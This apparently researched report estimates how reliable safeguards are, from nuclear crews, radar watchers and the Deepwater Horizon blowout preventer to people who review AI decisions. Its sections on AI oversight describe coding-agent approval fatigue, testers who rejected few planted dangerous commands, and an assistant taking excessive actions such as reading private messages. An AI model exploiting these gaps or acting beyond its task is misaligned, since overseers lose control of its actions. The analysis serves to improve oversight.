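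One accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, the heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. In the easy version, 13 of the 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in time. In the hard version, a broken steam line and failed radiation monitors made the leak harder to recognize, and only seven crews identified and isolated the generator in time.

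The other accident was a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators. Crews had to start emergency cooling once the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. In the hard version, two of the three gauges stuck above 12%, so the readings would never meet that condition. Seven of the ten crews whose runs the researchers could analyse started emergency cooling too late. Three of these never displayed the trend lines that would have exposed the stuck gauges. Two displayed them but were too absorbed in another procedure to react. The last two suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply, and in one of these crews the supervisor disagreed with the operators who had doubts.

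Only one of the three successful crews had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had accidentally driven up the reactor's pressure, which was a separate reason to start the emergency cooling. Simply counting successes would overstate how well the crews diagnosed the problem.

Most analyst teams gave the hard feedwater task an error probability above 1 in 10, but many still underestimated it. Their estimates for a single task varied by about a factor of ten in the feedwater accidents and often by a factor of a hundred in the tube ruptures, even after NRC excluded the highest and lowest. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the error probabilities, so a regulator can't get a safe upper estimate just by choosing the right method.

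*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a smaller test at an American plant's training simulator, with four crews and nine teams of analysts. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Most analysts ranked the tasks correctly, but many again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest one. This time several teams used each method, and teams using the same method mostly produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other. Much of the remaining difference came from the analysts' decisions about how to apply the method.

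The failure rates in these experiments are too high to apply to a real plant. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), several tasks had stricter success criteria than an ordinary risk assessment would use, and many crews who missed the deadline later brought the accident under control. At Halden, all seven late crews in the feedwater accident started the emergency cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. They were also working without one of their usual operators.

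Simulator studies test too few crews to measure error rates on easy tasks precisely. If 14 crews attempt a task and all succeed, the 90% range for the error probability still runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%. The simulator results support the broad claim that crews often fail when their instruments mislead them, but they can't confirm that a nominal error probability of 1 in 1,000 is correct.

Estimates of human error may also be unreliable for newer control rooms. According to *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, companies typically rely on methods that predate computer-based controls. Earlier work for the regulator found that such methods can perform poorly on errors people make with computer interfaces.

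### Watching for rare events

Crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, but crews in a real control room may wait years for a failure. People are bad at watching for rare events.

The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps and had to press a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened about 24 times an hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half-hours. In later experiments, Mackworth prevented most of the decline by telling people after each signal whether they had caught it. That remedy is hard to apply to reactor accidents, which don't produce regular signals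 to give feedback on.

Many researchers have since reproduced the decline, though they disagree about its cause. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) tested 99 young adults and found that, over a session, they became more reluctant to report a signal, less able to tell signals from background, and more prone to lapses of attention.

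Most emergencies are much rarer than twenty-four signals an hour. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, and varied how often a tool appeared. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

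Some of those misses may have happened because people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row start pressing the key before they have finished looking. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many of the rare targets, even though they could correct their answers.

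In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern among professionals. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. These six knew they were in a study, which may explain part of the difference.

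A human watcher's probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises as demands become rarer, although engineers usually treat a safeguard's PFD as separate from the rate of demands. In 1,000 of the luggage pictures, cutting the number of tools from 100 to 10 would cut the misses from 16 to 3, which is about a fivefold improvement. A constant PFD would give a tenfold one. Serious accidents in well-run plants are far rarer than one in a hundred, and nobody knows how far the trend continues.

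### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known account of why these problems get worse as machines improve. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Watching is dull, and vigilance experiments suggest that people do it badly. The tasks left to the operator are the hard ones, and they tend to arise when something unusual has already gone wrong.

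Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade from lack of practice. Someone who has not been controlling the plant also lacks an up-to-date picture of its state, which takes time to build. The computer's decisions are also hard to check. If the designers chose a computer because it handles more information faster than a person can, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. People who review AI recommendations have the same difficulty. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

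The Halden crews fit part of this description. They practised for a burst steam generator tube twice a year but trained on starting the emergency cooling only once every six years. But all ten crews managed the easy version of the feedwater accident, so a lack of practice can't fully explain why seven failed the hard version.

More direct evidence comes from airline pilots, who spend most of each flight supervising an autopilot. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation removed. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge's argument seems to apply more strongly to thinking, including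 diagnosing faults, than to physical skill.

An automated plant may still have fewer accidents than a manual one, even if its operators are less reliable, because they need to step in so much less often. But it is a mistake to measure how well people perform when they run a machine all day and assume they will do as well after years of watching it run itself.

### Adding a second checker

If one person misses 1 fault in 100, an obvious remedy is to have a second person check. If the second also misses 1 in 100 and the two are independent, both will miss only 1 fault in 10,000. But they may read the same faulty gauge, follow the same misleading procedure, or trust each other too much. THERP allows for this by raising the second person's error probability in cases where the first has already failed:

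P(second misses, given that the first missed) = a + (1 − a)k,

where k is the second person's ordinary error probability and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook offers five levels. With k = 0.01 and a first checker who misses 1 in 100, they give the following results:

| Dependence | a | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
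| Low | 1/20 | 6% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | About 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | About 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the second checker only halves the number of missed faults, and making that checker more accurate would hardly help. If the second checker's own error probability fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the pair would still miss about 1 in 200 faults, because nearly all of their joint failures come from what they have in common. Giving the second checker a different instrument, or having them reach a judgement before hearing the first checker's, would help more.

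How much dependence to assume is largely guesswork. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the five values never had a documented basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They tried to measure dependence from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with the handbook's 50% for high dependence. Each estimate is based on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and pairs with no double failures are not included, so the estimates are probably too high. They also concern successive actions by the same operator, which may be more closely linked than the work of two people.

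The Halden experiment suggests the opposite. Seven crews missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling, but all seven started it within the 25 minutes they had left. Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least an even chance of failing again, so the probability of all seven succeeding would have been at most 1 in 128. Most of the analysts had used THERP's approach and were too pessimistic. The crews recovered partly because the fault became much easier to spot once the steam generators were empty and the stuck gauges showed flat lines at different levels. New information makes a second attempt more likely to succeed, and analysts can overlook this if they ask only THERP's usual questions about whether the people, place and procedure are the same.

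### Manual shutdown of a reactor

If the automatic system fails to shut down a reactor, the operators can press a button to do it themselves. Newberry (2001), in the NRC memo *Final Reports*, summarised estimates of how much this backup helps for two designs by Babcock & Wilcox, each named after a plant that uses it.

| Design | Chance of failed shutdown, automatic system only | With credit for manual shutdown | Improvement |
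|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 115 million | About 90 times |
| Davis-Besse | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | About 2 times |

These figures are modelled from component failures and tests from 1984 to 1998, because too few shutdowns have been observed to measure the rates directly. If read as a PFD for the manual backup, they imply that when the automatic system has already failed, the backup would also fail about one time in 90 at Oconee and about one time in two at Davis-Besse.

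The almost 50-fold difference in apparent operator reliability between the two designs more likely comes from the equipment between the button and the control rods than from the operators themselves. A manual command can get around a failed sensor or computer, but it is useless if the fault is in a part that the manual and automatic routes share. In the Davis-Besse model, about half of the failures seem to be in shared parts.

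The history of the Oconee estimate supports this reading. A draft of the study described the benefit of manual shutdown there as limited, because the circuit breakers that cut power to the control rods might fail together. The plants' owners pointed out that the analysts had modelled four breakers when the design has six. The draft's largest cause of failure, which made up 52% of the total, would have left enough rods free to shut the reactor down. The analysts corrected the breakers, added an electronic shutdown route they had left out and changed the criterion for a successful shutdown. These changes to the model, rather than any improvement in the operators, raised the estimated benefit of manual shutdown to ninetyfold.

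### Petrov and the Uber test car

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, which stopped the warning from being passed up the chain of command as a real one. He later told the Washington Post that he had doubted a real attack would begin with only five missiles and had not fully trusted the new satellite system. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so it is unknown whether a different report would have led to war.

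The human safeguard failed in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The woman in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at a phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to brake only after it. The Board blamed her inattention, and also Uber's poor supervision of its test drivers and failure to guard against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two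 to one.

An alarm alerted Petrov, who then had to diagnose the problem and decide what to report. The Uber driver, by contrast, had to notice a rare event after long stretches in which the car needed no help, which is close to what Mackworth's volunteers found difficult. A person can catch an error that a machine's designers did not foresee, as Petrov did, but the Uber case shows that having a trained and responsible person present does not guarantee any protection.

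Neither case gives a failure rate. Even if officers in Petrov's position got it wrong 19 times out of 20, a single trial would still have a 5% chance of success. Petrov's scepticism was also right only because the alarm was false, and the same judgement during a real attack would have meant missing a real warning. People remember both events because the stakes were so high or the outcome so bad. An estimate of reliability would also need the forgotten cases, in which other officers dealt with false alarms and other test drivers braked in time.

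## How reliably people review the decisions of automated and AI systems

A reviewer starts with an easier task than a plant operator, who has to notice unaided that something is wrong. The system presents each decision before it takes effect, and the reviewer only has to approve, reject or correct it. Doctors review diagnoses that software suggests, loan officers review credit recommendations, and programmers review commands before an AI agent runs them.

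The best-known weakness of having people check automated decisions is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and disregard evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, where the reviewer accepts wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the reviewer misses something the system did not flag. For example, a radiologist might agree with software that marks a harmless shadow on a scan as a tumour, or overlook a real tumour that the software did not mark.

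Describing a reviewer's reliability requires both the share of wrong outputs they catch and the share of correct outputs they overrule. The share of wrong outputs they miss is their probability of failure on demand (PFD).

### Doctors and AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product would make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, but readers who rarely see mistakes also have less reason to suspect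 them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested real AI advice with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, the physicians saw an AI assistant's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported that choice, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

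According to the published counts, the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of those, about a third. In all 31, the physician had already been right before seeing the advice. When the assistant was right, physicians still ended with a wrong answer 10% of the time. Copying every answer from the assistant would have scored 87.5%, five points more than the physicians scored.

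When the assistant was wrong, whether physicians kept their own right answer depended heavily on its citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases where none of the cited passages seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 where a passage did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked convincing. Citations are supposed to help readers check an answer, but physicians often seem to have relied on them instead of checking.

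Other trials have found that doctors using an AI system do not reliably outperform the system alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved the physicians' scores, but physicians with AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone. In the more recent trial, this was true whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

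Some studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they measure harm as a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). In another trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong advice caused harm in 0.2% of observations. If the lung software was wrong in 2% of cases, for example, that rate would mean it misled the pathologist in a tenth of those cases.

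People may also defer less to AI in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show that they would have caught a wrong assessment.

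### When a reviewer improves on the system

Whether a reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes depends on how good the system already is. If the system is wrong with probability a, and the reviewer catches a share c of wrong outputs and wrongly overrules a share f of right ones, the pair is wrong with probability

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f.

If a system's error rate is a, and a reviewer catches a fraction c of its errors but overrules a fraction f of its correct outputs, review reduces errors only if ac > (1 − a)f. In the skin-disease study, the physicians prevented mistakes in about 4% of decisions and added mistakes in about 9%. The condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. If a system is wrong once in 100 outputs, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors still increases the total number of errors if they overrule more than 1 in 110 of its correct outputs.

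This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is often unreasonable. Blocking a harmless command may delay a programmer by a minute, while approving a harmful one may destroy the company's database. If a missed error is k times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the reviewer is worth having when kac > (1 − a)f. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than the system can therefore still be a useful safeguard if they catch the dangerous errors.

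### Hiring and lending

The European Commission (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a "fair" AI system or one that discriminated. They followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whichever system made them. They were not approving everything automatically, but they rejected the discriminatory system's recommendations no more often than the fair system's. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is catching errors.

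Bias is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because it may be invisible in any one case. A recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable even if the system rejects far too many women. A reviewer who sees only individual applications lacks the information to notice this, however carefully they read each one.

### Approving the actions of software agents

AI agents that write code often ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, so users get into the habit of approving them. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The request itself may not recommend approval, so this habit is closer to the decline in vigilance among people who watch for rare events than to deference to advice.

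The largest test of such reviewers comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to classify each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

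The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that it missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

Anthropic sells the agent and was explaining why it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and the announcement gives no figures for how often the testers or the automated check blocked safe commands. But the company's usage data suggest that real users are not very careful either. They approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those requests probably deserve approval.

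*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate among people with no software background. Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Unwanted actions were far more common than they would be in real use, which probably made them easier to catch. People may also have allowed some excessive actions because they wanted them, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed.

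A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged for review. These included all seven excessive actions, but the group blocked only 53.9% of those seven. People in a third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, though its members reported feeling as much in control as the others.

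In a survey of 203 professional developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code afterwards will not reveal that the agent copied a password or deleted a file while working. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to ensure careful checking.

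### A million actions a day

Even a good reviewer lets many errors through if the volume is large. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, one action in 100,000 is harmful, and people review every action and catch 90% of the harmful ones. Of the ten harmful actions each day, one gets through on average, or 365 a year. To let only one through a year, the reviewers could miss no more than 1 in 3,650 harmful actions, a PFD of about 0.0003, which is in the SIL 3 band.

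Reviewing a million actions a day would also take about 275 people working eight hours without a break, if each decision took about eight seconds, as it did for Yan's participants. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, each reviewer would see a harmful one roughly once a month. As in the luggage searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, so a 90% catch rate looks optimistic at that frequency. If the reviewers also wrongly rejected 1% of safe actions, they would block about 10,000 safe actions a day to catch nine harmful ones.

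The company could instead review a random sample, or use an automated filter to pick out the riskiest actions. If d is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, then 10(1 − dc) harmful actions get through each day. The table assumes a filter that flags 1% of all actions and 95% of the harmful ones.

| Method | Actions people review per day | Harmful actions that get through per day |
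|---|---|---|
| Review everything, catch 90% | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Review everything, catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | 1,000,000 | 8.6 |
| Review a random 1%, catch 90% | 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Review the 1% that the filter flags, catch 90% | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Block everything the filter flags | 0 | 0.5 |

Random sampling prevents almost no harmful actions, but it can reveal a change in the system's behavior. If a faulty update made one action in 1,000 harmful, the first day's sample would include about nine harmful actions.

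Escalating only the actions that a filter flags as risky is nearly as effective as reviewing every action and takes a hundredth of the work. About one in 1,000 flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 overall, and reviewers can spend longer on each, so their catch rate should also improve. But this design makes some errors of omission unavoidable, because the filter would fail to flag one harmful action every two days and even a perfect reviewer would never see it.

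Blocking everything the filter flags is safest, but it stops nearly 10,000 harmless actions a day. A person asked to release the harmless ones may also release a harmful one. In Yan's study, the model escalated all seven excessive actions, and the participants approved 46% of them. Blocking all ten escalated actions would have stopped every excessive action, but also 3 of the 11 necessary ones. When people make the final decision, a missed error does less harm if the action can be undone. More than half of the responses in the survey by Wu and colleagues indicated that developers would give agents more freedom if the agents were bounded, observable or reversible.

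### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), the overseer must be able to learn the system's capabilities and limits, detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and stop it or change its operation. The oversight should match the risk and the setting.

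Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for technical standards that developers could follow to show compliance. By October 2026 these bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

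Critics object that the Act assumes an ability nobody has tested. While it was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that it assumes systems are designed so that oversight will work. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, but it sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A permission request that describes a command accurately and has a working "reject" button could plausibly satisfy much of the list, even if its users rejected only 14% of dangerous commands.

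The article proposed that developers run randomised trials of human oversight before a high-risk system goes on the market, and that the system not be deployed in its current form if people could not prevent its biases. A policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) similarly recommended against relying on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

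### Conditions for effective review

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many reviewers in these experiments had little chance of succeeding. Oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine, for example, mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Saghafian and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to intervene.

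Reviewers' knowledge should come at least partly from outside the system. In the skin-disease study, when the AI was wrong, only physicians who had reached the right answer before seeing its advice ended up right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check independently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so this deference may become a bigger problem for people who oversee advanced AI.

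People assigned to oversee an automated system may have no real power over it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm. The EDPS adds that reviewers who do have the power to overrule a system may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

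More time probably also helps, although the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure did not accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it, their errors were larger. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may take more care over a few important decisions than over hundreds of small ones, though there may also be good reason to reject plans more often.

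Feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers stay alert, but it may not help people review advice, which is a different task. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

An employer can test whether a particular review arrangement works by slipping known errors into the normal flow of work, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 29 out of 29, the employer can be 95% confident that the catch rate is above 90%, provided the test errors resemble real ones. The errors must also be rare enough that reviewers don't start to expect them, so a realistic test needs many reviewers or a long time. The test also needs some correct outputs that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect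 score.

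## How reliable physical fail-safes have proved

Boredom and deference to a computer's advice don't affect physical fail-safes as they do people, but devices can stick, lose power, or face conditions in which nobody has tested them. Their record is mixed. By one estimate, the emergency power systems at American reactors fail to start about 6 times in 10,000. The blades meant to cut and seal an offshore well failed half of a small set of tests, once engineers allowed for the pressure at the seabed.

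### Fail-safe designs and backups

Designers can make a system fail-safe by having a loss of power trigger the safe state. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, for example, so a burst hose stops the train. Designers can also use passive devices, which work by gravity, heat or pressure and need no power or signal. In a fire sprinkler, heat bursts a glass bulb that was holding back the water. Interlocks physically prevent dangerous actions. Opening a microwave oven's door, for instance, breaks the circuit so the oven can't run.

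Fail-safe design causes more unnecessary shutdowns. With fail-safe brakes, for example, every burst hose stops a train. The design also needs a safe state that the system can reach and stay in without help. A train can stop, but an airliner in flight can't. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs electric pumps to cool it. If the grid fails, a backup has to start and run until power returns.

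Suppose a backup has a chance s of not starting, fails λ times per hour once it is running, and has to run for T hours. Its chance of failing at some point is

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − e^(−λT)).

A generator that starts 99% of the time and fails on average once per 1,000 hours of running has a 3.3% chance of failing in a 24-hour outage. In a week-long outage, the chance rises to 16% if nobody repairs it. A reliability figure for a backup therefore means little without the number of hours the backup has to run.

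### Emergency power at American reactors

When a nuclear plant loses its connection to the grid, emergency generators, most of them diesel, take over. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, estimated for the NRC how often these systems would fail at 93 reactors. On average, a reactor's system has a 5.7 in 10,000 chance of failing to start, which is in the SIL 3 band, and a 1.8 in 1,000 chance of failing at some point in 24 hours, which is in the SIL 2 band.

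| Generators at the reactor | Fails to start | Fails at some point in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two, of which it needs one | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 340 |
| Three, of which it needs one | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 780 |
| Four or more, of which it needs one | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 2,200 |
| All 93 reactors | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 560 |

Complete failures of a plant's emergency power are too rare to count, so Ma estimated these figures by modelling each plant from the failure rates of individual parts, such as generators, circuit breakers and cooling pumps. The generators contribute most to the total. The models include the time generators spend out of service for tests and maintenance. They leave out mistakes by staff, which would raise the figures, and recovery by staff during the outage, which would lower them.

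The model's results vary widely around the averages. The middle 90% of results for failure to start run from about 1 in 50 million to 1 in 365, and the median is about 1 in 23,000. The mean is 13 times the median because the worst results dominate it. The spread comes partly from design differences between plants and partly from uncertainty about the failure rates. Ma also applied the same national failure rates to every plant, so the model gives a badly maintained plant the same result as a well-maintained one of the same design.

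Over the most recent ten years, the estimated chance of failure in 24 hours fell by a statistically significant amount, but the chance of failing to start showed no clear trend.

### Portable generators

After a tsunami knocked out most of the emergency generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, American operators bought portable generators, pumps and compressors as a further backup. Linthicum and Powell, in *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, pooled the records of 99 plants up to about 2019. They estimated that a portable diesel generator fails to start on 4.35% of attempts and, once started, has a 24.7% chance of failing within 24 hours.

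The 24-hour figure rests on very little running. Staff rarely ran the equipment for more than an hour in a test, and where a plant had not reported running times, the analysts assumed half an hour or an hour per test. For most equipment they estimated the failure rate as

λ = (n + ½)/t,

where n is the number of failures and t the total hours of running. (The extra half is a standard statistical correction that keeps the estimate above zero when nobody has seen a failure.) A few failures divided by a small number of hours gives a high rate, in this case about 0.0103 per hour, or one failure in 97 hours.

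Linthicum and Powell appear to have calculated their published figure by multiplying this rate by 24, an approximation that is accurate only for small probabilities. The exponential formula gives 22%. For portable air compressors, it gives 49% rather than the published 68%.

A larger uncertainty is whether the rate stays constant. In an hour-long test, a rate of 0.0103 means about 1% of generators fail after starting. If all those failures came from faults that show up in the first hour, such as a loose hose, the chance of failing in 24 hours would also be about 1%. If failures continue at the same rate, the chance is 22%. It could be higher if some faults, such as a slowly clogging filter, take many hours to stop the engine. Hour-long tests can't show which of these is true. Linthicum and Powell suspected that the records included early problems with new equipment, and they planned an update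 with data to the end of 2021.

The start figure is more certain, but it depends on what counts as a failure. The analysts counted a generator with a flat battery that staff could have fixed within 15 minutes, but not one that started after a few quick attempts.

Ma's figures for the permanent systems cover all the generators at a reactor, so they can't be compared directly with figures for a single portable generator. If two portable generators failed independently, both would fail to start about once in 530 attempts, roughly twice as often as the permanent systems with two generators. Over 24 hours, at the constant rate, both would fail about once in 16 outages, more than 20 times as often as those permanent systems. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from the doubtful figure for failures while running.

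### How a blowout preventer works

Drillers normally hold back the oil and gas in a well with the weight of drilling mud. If the pressure below overcomes the mud, fluid enters the well, which drillers call a kick. They can then close the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well. The one under the Deepwater Horizon rig was 57 feet tall and weighed about 400 tons, according to the National Academies' *Blowout Preventer System* (2012), which examined its failure.

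Most of the valves in the blowout preventer stack squeeze a seal around the drill pipe, which stops flow outside the pipe but leaves its inside open. The last resort is the blind shear ram, which has to cut the pipe and close the whole well. Hydraulic pistons drive two steel blades towards each other. The blades crush the pipe until the metal breaks, slide past each other, and press into seals on the far side.

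Shear rams work best when the drill pipe hangs straight and taut, so that the cut ends pull apart. Lengths of pipe screw together at thick joints that most shear rams can't cut, and these joints make up 5% to 8% of the total length. If the blades close at a random point, the joints alone give a ram a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at least 1 in 20. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had no instrument to show them where the joints were, and the rig's blowout preventer had only one blind shear ram.

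A blind shear ram also needs stored hydraulic pressure and a signal before it will close, so it is not fail-safe in the way a train's air brake is. The National Academies recommended that future blowout preventers close whenever the system fails.

### The failure at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas began to flow into the Macondo well beneath the Deepwater Horizon. The crew noticed only when mud spilled out at the surface, more than 50 minutes later. They closed one of the blowout preventer's seals around the pipe, but it leaked. They then closed two stronger ones, which held. By then, gas had passed the preventer and was rising through the tube that connected it to the rig. The gas exploded within minutes, and 11 people died.

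About seven minutes after the explosion, the crew tried an emergency disconnection, which should have closed the shear ram and released the rig. It failed because the explosion or the fire had destroyed the control cables. Losing contact with the rig should also have closed the ram, but it probably did not, possibly because of a weak battery in one control unit and a miswired valve in the other. The companies involved dispute both faults. The National Academies concluded that the ram's blades most likely closed on 22 April, when an underwater robot cut a pin to trigger them.

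The pipe had meanwhile buckled and was pressing against one side of the preventer. The blades did not reach all the way across, so they cut only part of the pipe and crushed the rest, and the crushed metal kept them from closing far enough to seal. Forensic investigators thought the flow from the well had pushed the pipe upwards, while the National Academies found it more plausible that the pipe above had dropped onto it. In either case the pipe was under compression, and nobody had designed or tested the ram for that.

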